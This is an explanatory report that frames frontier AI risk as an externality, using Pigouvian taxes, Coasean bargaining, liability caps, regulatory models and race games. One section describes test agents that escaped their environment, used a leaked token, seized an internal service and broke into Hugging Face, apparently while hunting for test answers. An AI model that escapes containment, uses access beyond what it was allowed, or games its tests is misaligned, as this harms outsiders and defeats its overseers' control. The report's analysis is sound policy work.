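# AI Risk as an Externality, and Whether the Public Can Make an Informed Choice About It

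## What is an externality, and what does the word mean for AI?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. By the autumn of 2026, some of their own staff were publicly warning that the technology could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI believe this could happen by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making models behave as people intend, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported both statements and described the companies as still going "full speed ahead." *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees across the major companies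 had signed a petition in July for some way of slowing down. Critics reply that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that suit them.

If the staff are even partly right, most of the people in danger own no shares in the companies and had no part in the decision to build anything. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the activity's price does not reflect. Internalising such a cost means making the party that causes it take it into account, whether through tax, liability, rules or agreement.

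For AI, the activity in question is usually a training bet, a lab's decision to train and use a stronger model before anyone knows what it can do or how it will behave. Any public release comes later. Labs also use new models internally, which can endanger outsiders who have bought nothing.

### A factory and its smoke

Suppose a factory earns its owner $80,000 a year. Its smoke dirties the washing, spoils the gardens and darkens the rooms of 200 nearby homes. This costs each household $600 a year in cleaning, repairs and extra lighting, or $120,000 in total. The town would be $40,000 a year better off with the factory shut, but the owner gains $80,000 by running it and pays nothing towards the neighbours' losses.

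The washing and the lamps come from *The Economics of Welfare*, by the British economist Arthur Pigou, first published in 1920. Pigou did not use the word "externality", but he described cases in which one person provides a paid service to another and in doing so harms third parties, who have no practical way of enforcing compensation. He proposed that the state tax such activities and subsidise those whose benefits go unpaid. Later economists specified that the tax should equal the harm to third parties.

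If that tax is $120,000 a year for as long as the smoke continues, the owner can no longer profit by polluting. If nothing can stop the smoke, the factory closes. If a filter would stop it for $30,000 a year, the owner buys the filter, pays no tax and keeps $50,000, and the neighbours lose nothing. The filter was always worth its price to the town, but without the tax it would have cost the owner $30,000 a year and saved the owner nothing.

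In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase thought that this way of reasoning overlooked half of the problem. Sparing the neighbours harms the owner and the owner's customers, so the task is to find out which harm is more serious. An externality therefore doesn't by itself show that the activity should stop. The same is true of AI, because a lab's customers would lose something if it slowed down.

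Coase also showed that a tax may be unnecessary. Suppose the smoke harms a single neighbour, a laundry that bears the whole $120,000. The laundry could offer the owner $40,000 a year to run the filter, which would leave the owner $10,000 better off and the laundry $80,000 better off. If the law instead gave the laundry a right to clean air, the owner would have to buy the filter himself. The owner installs the filter under either rule, and the rule affects only who pays for it.

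All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Two hundred households would have to find one another, agree on shares and deal with those who hope to get clean air without paying their share, and the cost of doing so could easily exceed the gain. Coase accepted this and thought government regulation particularly likely to do better than the market in cases like smoke, which involve many people. But he added that regulators also make costly mistakes, and that leaving a harm alone sometimes costs less than fixing it.

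Frontier AI affects about eight billion people, and some of those with the most at stake are not yet born. No clear legal rule gives the public a right to be free of the risk, or the labs a right to impose it, so a bargain over the risk would have no agreed starting point. The parties also disagree about the size of the harm. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* likens the situation to a pollution problem in which people disagree about whether the pollution is good or bad. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that a Pigouvian tax also fails to achieve the best outcome when beliefs about the risk differ and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

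In another of Coase's examples, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device to prevent it costs the owner $90, but the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A tax on the factory leads the owner to spend $90 when $40 would have been enough. Some of AI's outside costs are similar. For example, a hospital may be able to protect itself against AI-assisted hacking more cheaply than a lab can prevent it. But outsiders can't take such precautions against a model that has escaped human control, or move away from it, so Coase's objection to putting the whole burden on the producer is much weaker in that case.

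An internality is a long-term harm to oneself that a person overlooks when deciding to consume something. Smoking causes an internality when it damages the smoker's lungs and an externality when it harms other people in the room. Someone who relies on a chatbot until their own writing gets worse has also suffered an internality, and a good warning might have helped, because users can stop. But stopping wouldn't protect them from a runaway model, which endangers people who have never used a chatbot as much as it endangers the heaviest users.

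### Who bears AI's outside costs

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) discuss eight harms that might count as externalities, including misinformation, discrimination and leaks of private data. Four kinds of cost are enough to show the range, from those a meter can record to those nobody can measure.

The costs of electricity and water use are the easiest to trace. Data centres use a lot of both, and people who live nearby pay through higher bills and through taxes for network upgrades. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If a utility builds for demand that fails to appear, it can spread the cost over all its customers, so residents pay for capacity that nobody uses. Ohio's regulator has since required large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they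 contract for, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. This is a fairly pure example of internalisation, and it is possible because utilities already measure consumption. Separating AI's share of that consumption from everything else a data centre does is harder.

When a firm replaces a clerk with a model, it is harder to argue that the clerk's loss is an externality. Pigou rejected the same argument when canal owners made it against railways and town gasworks made it against electric light. He reasoned that if a better process lowers prices, buyers gain what the old producers lose, so society as a whole is no poorer. Faivre and Cen likewise hold that replacing labour is not in itself an externality. They focus on what happens when the same skills lose their value in many occupations at once. Displaced workers then spend less and need more public support, just as payroll tax revenue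 falls. Those costs do fall on third parties, but they are hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary productivity growth. Even where Pigou is right that society as a whole is no poorer, the clerk has still lost a job.

With misuse, someone outside the lab uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or, in the extreme case, developing a biological weapon. The lab keeps its revenue, while the victims bear the losses and a much wider group pays for insurance and stronger defences. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct an attack afterwards, but the lab has to decide whether to release the model before anyone knows which of its abilities criminals will exploit, or which criminals will do it.

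Loss of human control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The possible victims are everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later, and any estimate of the likelihood relies heavily on judgement. Faivre and Cen argue that the prospect imposes costs even if the disaster never comes, through fear and society's response to it. This argument is weak because a groundless scare would impose the same costs, and the better reason to count the risk as an externality is that the danger may be real.

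From here on, this report focuses on misuse and loss of control, and mentions power bills and lost jobs only for comparison. At their worst, both misuse and loss of control pose catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, up to extinction.

### The price of a small chance of death

Unlike the daily damage from smoke, an AI catastrophe may never happen. But governments treat a chance of death as a present cost, and they have a standard way to estimate that cost.

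If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, it will kill one of them on average. If each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. That total is called the value of a statistical life. It adds up what many people would pay for a little more safety, and doesn't put a price on any particular person. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

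The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the method to AI with the rounder figure of $10 million. For a 1% risk of death, the arithmetic is

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

That $100,000 is more than a year of average American output, about $85,000 per person. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the $100,000 covers all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty or more, while output is annual. Jones estimates that if the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, the sum is equivalent to roughly 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how much the spending would reduce the risk. For about 340 million Americans, $100,000 each comes to $34 trillion, excluding people in other countries and people not yet born. Jones concludes that the actions of the AI labs carry "huge externalities".

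Jones assumes the 1% probability, and regards it as fairly conservative. The result is proportional to it, so at 0.1% the sum is $10,000 per person. The method also works best for small risks. People who would pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of death will not necessarily pay a thousand times as much to escape a 1-in-100 chance, if only because many of them do not have the money. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of an air-pollution rule because it said its usual figures conveyed more certainty than they deserved, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*. Yet the deaths that air pollution causes are far better documented than anything about AI catastrophe. Jones's calculation does not estimate the probability of catastrophe, and is best read as showing that even a small probability,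 if it is real, implies a very large external cost.

### Not paid and not asked

Some people who campaign on AI risk recommend the word "externality" because it persuades people. Left-leaning students hear a criticism of profit-seeking companies, and economists hear a familiar kind of market failure. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* makes the same case to libertarians, arguing that wanting large externalities internalised is compatible with their general outlook. None of this is evidence about the size of the risk.

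People who use the word also tend to combine two complaints, that the labs do not compensate the outsiders they put at risk and that nobody asked the outsiders. The factory example shows that these are separate problems. A smoke tax may cut the smoke to exactly the right amount, but the neighbours have no say and receive no money, since, as Coase pointed out, the proceeds are not meant for them. If a court instead orders the owner to pay each household its $600 a year, the neighbours are compensated, but a family that would have refused the smoke at any price still has to live with it. If a town meeting votes to allow the factory and awards no compensation, the neighbours have a say but receive no money. A bargain of the kind Coase described, which every household is free to turn down, would meet both complaints, but eight billion people have no way to negotiate one.

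Coxon, quoted by Ghaffary, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". That is mainly a complaint about permission. Taxes and damages can make labs pay for the risk they impose on others, but they don't settle whether anyone had the right to take that risk. That is a question about consent and political authority, and it would remain even if a lab could fully insure every person alive.

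## How does a lab's decision to train a model put risk on other people?

When a lab decides to train a model, it commits money in the hope of having a product months later. As the project proceeds, the lab would lose more by stopping, and the number of people the model could harm tends to grow.

### From funding to release

The bet starts when a lab raises money and commits it to chips, electricity and staff. Investors, employees and suppliers stand to gain. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a share sale that promised its employees and executives payouts of millions or even billions of dollars. At this point the model endangers nobody, and stopping is easy because investors can refuse to pay and the board can drop the plan. Stopping gets harder once the money is spent. Suppose a lab wouldn't pay $10 billion for a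 model that will earn it $8 billion. If it has already spent $5 billion that it can't recover, it will still finish the model, because doing so costs another $5 billion and brings in $8 billion.

In training, a lab repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its performance on tasks. Some of those tasks now involve using a computer, so a model can affect outsiders before its training ends. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a training run in May in which an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) needed a missing file. The agent searched for it on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, using a site user's login token that had leaked online. OpenAI stood to gain a more capable model from the run, which only it could have stopped. The token's owner gained nothing and had no way of knowing that the run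 existed.

A lab finds out what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. To measure a model's full hacking ability, OpenAI switches off the safeguards that would stop customers from using it for attacks. The lab learns from this, and the public benefits if that knowledge leads to better safeguards. But the test can do harm if the model gets out of the test environment, and only the lab can call off the test.

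The lab can also use the model internally, on its own code and research. The lab benefits immediately, while outsiders are exposed to whatever the model does beyond the company's network. Because the lab isn't selling the model, customers have no chance to refuse it.

Releasing a model adds users, the largest group to benefit, and exposes anyone a user might attack. Users can stop using the model, but that doesn't protect them from other users. The lab can withdraw it. Governments can step in only if they have the legal power and know enough to use it. In September 2026, TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its newest model, Mythos 5.1, before release.

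Some labs release a model in steps, but they may not be able to keep early access limited. In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to a restricted group, under the name Project Glasswing. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports of unauthorised use of the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

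OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside its research network. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company shut the service down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

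Hugging Face could act only once the attack had reached it. Its staff detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

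The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, although OpenAI saw no evidence of wider damage to those services.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. It gave no figure for the cost. When it tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to run an openly available model on its own machines.

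OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Experts who spoke to Forlini valued the time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. The company also stopped training for two weeks and adopted safeguards that add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to this one incident.

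OpenAI spent all of that on its own investigation and security. In its July statement, it offered Hugging Face help with the forensic work and access to its models for defence, but did not mention payment. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for $100 million worth of computing power so that the site's community could build cyber defences. As The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out, this was neither a lawsuit nor a request for cash. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared in late July.

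As far as the public record shows, Hugging Face had to clean up after the accident itself, just as the factory's neighbours had to redo their own washing. OpenAI also suffered from the accident, and Forlini expected its handling of it to affect its share price. A rule that applied only when a lab releases a model would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage.

### The most a company can lose

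OpenAI could surely have paid Hugging Face's costs, but no lab could pay for a catastrophe. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI. If a criminal used one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage, Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid in full. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a company that cannot pay the damages a court could award.

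The following example is invented, apart from those two figures. A lab worth $800 billion expects to gain $20 billion from a new model, which has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss and its expected net gain are

1% × $800 billion = $8 billion

$20 billion − $8 billion = $12 billion.

The lab goes ahead. It would do the same if the possible damage were $50 trillion, because everything beyond the first $800 billion falls on somebody else. For the world as a whole, the sums are

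1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

$20 billion − $50 billion = −$30 billion.

Training the model is therefore a good bet for the lab but a bad one for the world. Even if a court gave the victims everything the lab owned, they would recover only 16 cents for each dollar lost. The other $42 billion of expected harm is an externality that no lawsuit could make the lab pay for.

Now suppose that the model is also worth $40 billion to its users, over and above what they pay for it. The world's expected result becomes

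$20 billion + $40 billion − $50 billion = +$10 billion.

A bet can therefore be good overall even if it has a huge external cost, as Coase would have expected. But the lab still gains $12 billion, which is more than the total net gain. People outside the lab are $2 billion worse off as a group, counting both the users' gains and the victims' uncompensated losses.

The cap on the lab's losses still matters when the total is positive, because the lab would also go ahead at some risks that make the total negative. At a 1% chance of disaster, both the lab and the world expect to gain. At 2%, the lab still expects to gain $4 billion and goes ahead, while the world expects to lose $40 billion. The lab will accept any risk below 2.5%, but the world expects to gain only if the risk is below 1.2%.

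Five trillion dollars of damage would be extraordinary for a cyberattack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that even $100 billion of damage would require a week-long blackout for around 100 million people, about ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. But $5 trillion is low for a catastrophe when measured in lives. At Jones's $10 million per statistical life, it corresponds to 500,000 deaths, and the loss from 80,000 deaths would equal the lab's entire value.

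Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent such disasters. Baker thinks this goes too far, and tries to measure how far a company's incentive falls short of society's. He takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same $5 trillion loss and assumes that a $400 billion loss would be enough to bankrupt the company. Eliminating this risk is then worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. Baker calculates that if each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, the company will spend $13.3 million on precautions, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The company has about a twelfth of society's incentive but spends more than a third of what society would want, because the most effective precautions come first. The exact share depends on how quickly Baker assumes the returns fall.

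*Radical Optionality*, a discussion of AI policy, rightly notes that labs also have strong reasons to protect their reputations and avoid provoking regulators. Damage to its reputation or a response from regulators can make a small accident cost a lab far more than the damages it pays. But a lab's reputation is already part of its $800 billion value, so the fear of losing it can't raise the cap on what the lab can lose.

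### When the developer and the public disagree

Even a lab with unlimited money could take too much risk if it thought the danger was smaller than other people did. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threat, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Guerreiro and colleagues built their model of regulation around this kind of disagreement, and revised it in May 2026.

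The model has two periods, the short run and the long run, with one developer and N identical households. The developer sells an AI product at a price p. Using it is worth u to a household, but it may harm the user by φᵢ². It may also harm everyone else, with each additional user harming every household by φₑ². (The squares keep the harm from being negative.) Nobody knows these amounts in advance. Eˢ is society's expectation of them and Eᵈ is the developer's, and the developer never expects more harm than society does. The developer's own exposure to the harm from other people's use is χ, which is 0 if it bears none and 1 if it bears as much as one household. The 2025 version allowed only χ = 1.

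In the long run, a household buys the product if

u − Eˢ(φᵢ²) ≥ p.

The outside harm is missing from this condition because a household suffers it whether or not it buys. The developer charges the highest price that households will pay, and releases the product if that price covers its own expected share of the outside harm:

u − Eˢ(φᵢ²) ≥ χEᵈ(φₑ²).

A social planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who counts everybody's gains and losses, would release it only if

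u − Eˢ(φᵢ²) ≥ (N + χ)Eˢ(φₑ²).

The planner counts the harm to all N households, using society's estimate of it, while the developer counts only the harm to itself, using its own estimate. Households' beliefs about the outside harm don't affect the developer's decision.

Suppose there are 1,000 households, the product is worth $100 to each after allowing for any harm to the user, and society expects each additional user to cause every household 20 cents of harm. Each additional user then brings $100 of benefit and about $200 of harm, so the planner refuses. The developer, with χ = 1, weighs $100 against at most 20 cents and releases the product. Every household buys it, even if all of them foresee the result, because abstaining would not protect a household from the other 999. Each pays the full $100 that the product is worth to it and suffers $200 of harm.

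A tax on actual damage would solve the problem if everyone held the same beliefs, because the developer would expect to pay for the harm to all N households. But a developer who expects 5 cents of harm where society expects 20 cents will expect a tax of $50 per user instead of $200, and will release the product anyway. A developer who expects no harm will ignore the tax.

The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate. This works in the long run, because a tax equal to the full price keeps a harmful product off the market whatever the developer believes. It is harder in the short run, when the developer can first sell to a limited group to learn how harmful the product is. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it wants a larger test than a cautious one does. The right tax therefore depends on the developer's optimism, which the regulator can't see and which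 developers could understate to lower their tax. A single tax rate makes some tests too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users directly, in two stages. In the first, it allows full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and otherwise limits the developer to a test. A test on μ₁ users produces useful information with probability (μ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes it certain and α is between 0 and 1, so the first few users teach the most. The best size for the test is

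μ₁ = κ(αΛˢN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Here Λˢ is the expected later benefit of acting on the information, divided by the expected net harm of adding one more user now. It also rises with β, the weight the model gives to the long run. If α is one half, doubling Λˢ quadruples the size of the test. In the second stage the regulator uses whatever the test has revealed to apply the planner's condition, and either approves the product or withdraws it.

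Approval with a limit on users achieves the best outcome in the model, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. A developer more optimistic than the regulator will always sell as much as the limit allows, so the regulator only has to choose the right limit. Approval also works when the developer's liability can't exceed its sales revenue. In that case, a tax on actual damage fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that another kind of tax would work equally well, one that confiscated a developer's revenue for departing from the efficient number of users. In practice, that is a limit on users enforced with a fine.

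The scheme also assumes that the product can be withdrawn and that withdrawing it ends the harm. If withdrawal is impossible, β is zero and a test has no value, because nobody can act on the results. The regulator must then permit or forbid the product based on its first estimate. This case is more realistic for an AI model that has escaped human control or whose files have been stolen.

In the model, the outside harm is also proportional to the number of users, so a system with no users does no harm. But the prototype that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. A small test is a safe way to learn about a chatbot that spreads false information, but a single copy of an AI that can break out of its test environment may be enough to do the damage. For such AI systems, two-stage approval would have to begin before internal testing, with limits on what the lab may train and requirements for how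 securely it must contain the result.

The assumption that developers are the optimists is also doubtful. According to TechCentral.ie, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more worried. If so, a regulator that relied on its own milder view might approve too much. But the developer's pessimism would not protect the public either. In the invented example, a developer who expected each additional user to cause $10 of harm per household, fifty times society's estimate, would still release the product, because it would weigh only its own $10 of harm against the $100 price.

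### When any one lab can go ahead

The model has a single developer, but several companies can train frontier models. Suppose that five labs could each build the same model, that it would do more harm than good, and that every lab cares only about the public's welfare. Each lab studies the evidence separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is worth building. If only one lab existed, the chance that somebody builds it would be 10%. With five, somebody builds it unless all five get the answer right, so the chance is

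1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

With ten labs, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic lab sets the risk for everyone, however cautious the others are. This happens even though the labs in this example aren't greedy or racing one another, and a race would make it worse. The curse also makes a tax on actual damage less effective, because the lab that goes ahead is likely to be the one that expects to pay the least.

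Labs could avoid much of the danger by pooling their judgement. If the five agreed to build the model only when at least three thought it worthwhile, the chance of a mistake would fall below 1%. Even without an agreement, a lab that is the only one that wants to proceed could take the others' restraint as evidence that it has missed something.

These figures assume that labs make mistakes independently, but labs read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. That makes the curse milder but a vote less useful, because three labs with the same blind spot provide little more protection than one.

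Giving every lab a veto would create the opposite problem. If the model were beneficial and each of the five labs had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one would veto it 41% of the time. A national regulator could replace the five judgements with its own, but it would have no power over a sixth lab in another country.

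## Is it still an externality if the developers would die too?

A factory owner can avoid the smoke by living upwind, but if AI killed everyone, the labs' founders, staff and investors would die too. That makes it less obvious that they are pushing the harm onto other people.

Matthew Barnett made this objection in June 2024, in a comment on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), which introduced a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge. The guide compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. Barnett replied that developers bear an existential risk along with everybody else, so it is unclear why they would race towards it if they were rational and fully informed. He added that AI has negative externalities, as every technology does, but also positive ones. Barnett thought the main danger was a "knowledge problem", meaning that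 nobody can easily predict the long-term effects of widespread AI use, so developers may act unwisely even if they would suffer the consequences in full.

The objection fits a more general argument that the more dangerous a technology is to the people who build and use it, the less they want it and the more reason they have to fix its faults. If flying were too dangerous to be worth it, passengers would stay at home and the airlines would close without anyone taxing them. Similarly, a lab that knew its next model had a 50% chance of killing everyone would presumably stop without a regulator telling it to.

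That is plausible at even odds. It is much less so at 1%.

### How much of the loss falls on developers

By Jones's method, a 1% risk of death costs Americans $34 trillion, or $100,000 each. For a lab's 5,000 staff, the total is

5,000 × $100,000 = $500 million.

The staff bear 1/68,000 of the American loss, and a much smaller share of the world's. If they considered only their own interests, they would turn down a $1 billion precaution that removed the whole risk, even though it would be worth far more than it cost to the country as a whole.

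The hypothetical lab from the previous section is worth $800 billion and expects to gain $20 billion from a model, so it would accept any risk below 2.5%. If its 5,000 staff also count their own lives, at $10 million each, the potential loss rises by $50 billion, and the limit falls only to about 2.4%. At the same rate, all American lives together are worth $3,400 trillion. Even with the users' $40 billion gain included, the country should accept the bet only if the risk of extinction is below about 1 in 57,000. Wider benefits from AI could raise the country's limit a good deal.

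Katja Grace had made the same point without dollar values in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, with a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. This person cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their own career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than a tenth of their career. They deploy the model because calling off the project would hurt their career badly. Since most of the loss would fall on others, they take more risk than is best for everyone.

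A developer's own expected loss from going ahead shrinks further if somebody else would build the model anyway. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a rival will release an equally dangerous model. Refusing then removes only a tenth of the 1% risk, so the developer's expected loss from going ahead falls from $100,000 to $10,000. The danger to the public is as large as before. Every lab can reason like this, and each may be right about the others. An article in Down To Earth in September 2026 called the race between labs perhaps the most important reason they keep building something they fear.

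Sharing the danger also gives developers less reason to be careful when the harm comes late or reaches only some people. Grace expects that many AI disasters would take decades to arrive, and people tend to care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. If criminals used a model to engineer a disease that killed 1% of humanity at random, about 50 of the 5,000 staff would die.

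Knowing about the danger doesn't reliably stop people either. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% and still works at Anthropic. Someone in that position may believe their work lowers the risk, so the choice isn't necessarily selfish or irrational.

### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

Competition can lead people to accept dangers that they share. During the Cold War, American officials kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air, although they knew that some might crash. In 1968, one crashed in Greenland, part of Denmark, which had declared itself free of nuclear weapons. The crash did not cause a nuclear explosion.

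Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a mathematical version of this problem. Two players, which Tan takes to be states, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI does what its makers intend, and is worth V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The follower gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The players' expected payoffs are

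Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a player compares moving first with moving second, it cancels. If the winner takes everything, so that S is zero, leading is better than following whenever

V > I/π,

however large D may be.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Let deployment cost $90 billion, let the chance of success be 90%, and let a catastrophe cost each player $1.8 trillion. Leading is better than following once AGI is worth more than $100 billion. But the expected loss from catastrophe is $180 billion, so a player with no rival would wait until AGI was worth $300 billion. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth $200 billion, the leader expects

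90% × $200 billion − 10% × $1.8 trillion − $90 billion = −$90 billion,

while the follower expects −$180 billion. Each player would rather lead, even though leading loses money. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would stretch from $100 billion to $500 billion, because the lower limit doesn't depend on D. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds its fire can survive, so a more destructive war gives both sides more reason to wait.

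One of Tan's remedies is to make the leader liable if the AGI proves unsafe. A player's own loss doesn't deter it, since the rival would inflict the same loss by going first. The liability therefore has to equal both players' losses, which is 2D, or $3.6 trillion here. The leader then waits until AGI is worth $500 billion, when the two players together break even. A liability of D, one player's loss, would raise the trigger to $300 billion, the old upper limit of the suicide region. Since nobody could collect after an extinction, Tan wants players to post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still help.

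The other remedy is to share the prize. The follower's share that makes the leader wait for the same $500 billion is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D) = 180/450 = 40%.

With a 60–40 split, the winner gets only an extra fifth of the prize, and an even split removes that advantage. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share the profits of AGI. The players would still have to agree on the split and trust the winner to honour it after gaining overwhelming power.

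Tan's social optimum counts only the two players' losses. If the players are states, D can include the harm to their citizens. If they are labs, D covers only what each lab and its people would lose, so 2D leaves out nearly everyone on Earth. The liability would then make each lab account for the harm it does to the other lab, but not for most of the harm it does to the public.

### When a shared danger produces restraint

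*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from similar assumptions and reaches a more hopeful result. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will certainly build AGI first and gain A, while the other gains B. Each has an even chance of being first if both choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

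With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 25% for x, one country's expected payoffs are:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is worth an extra 20, whatever c is. That is Tan's cancellation again. But if the rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains 20 and creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Restraint is stable when that danger costs more than the gain, or

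c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Below this level, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race, and both countries prefer the first.

The best response to a rival who is already racing is therefore the same in both models, but they differ on whether the rival could be persuaded to wait. Tan describes the RAND model as a choice made before the race begins and Tan's own as a race already under way. In the $200 billion example, each player gets nothing if neither deploys, which is better than the leader's −$90 billion, so a player who trusted the other to wait would wait too. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI built at the normal pace carries none of the catastrophic cost. If it carried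 some, only the extra danger from accelerating would discourage a country from doing so, and restraint would be harder to sustain.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) treats not building at all as an option. If catastrophe is nine times as bad for a player as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe cancels a 90% chance of winning. Above 10%, neither player wants to build if the other will refrain. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race between states a trust dilemma, which cooperation could resolve.

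Even if competitors trusted each other, they would still not count the public's losses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, there is an ongoing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, racing regardless is no longer a stable strategy.

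What counts as high depends on the firms' profits. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead, keeping pace with safety is at least as profitable as racing forever only when the yearly rate of disaster reaches

(1 − 0.5) × 20% = 10%.

At 9%, two firms that trusted each other completely would still earn more by racing, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 59%. The example leaves out the fear that real executives would have for their own lives, but it shows that ending the rivalry would not by itself reduce the risk to a level the public would choose.

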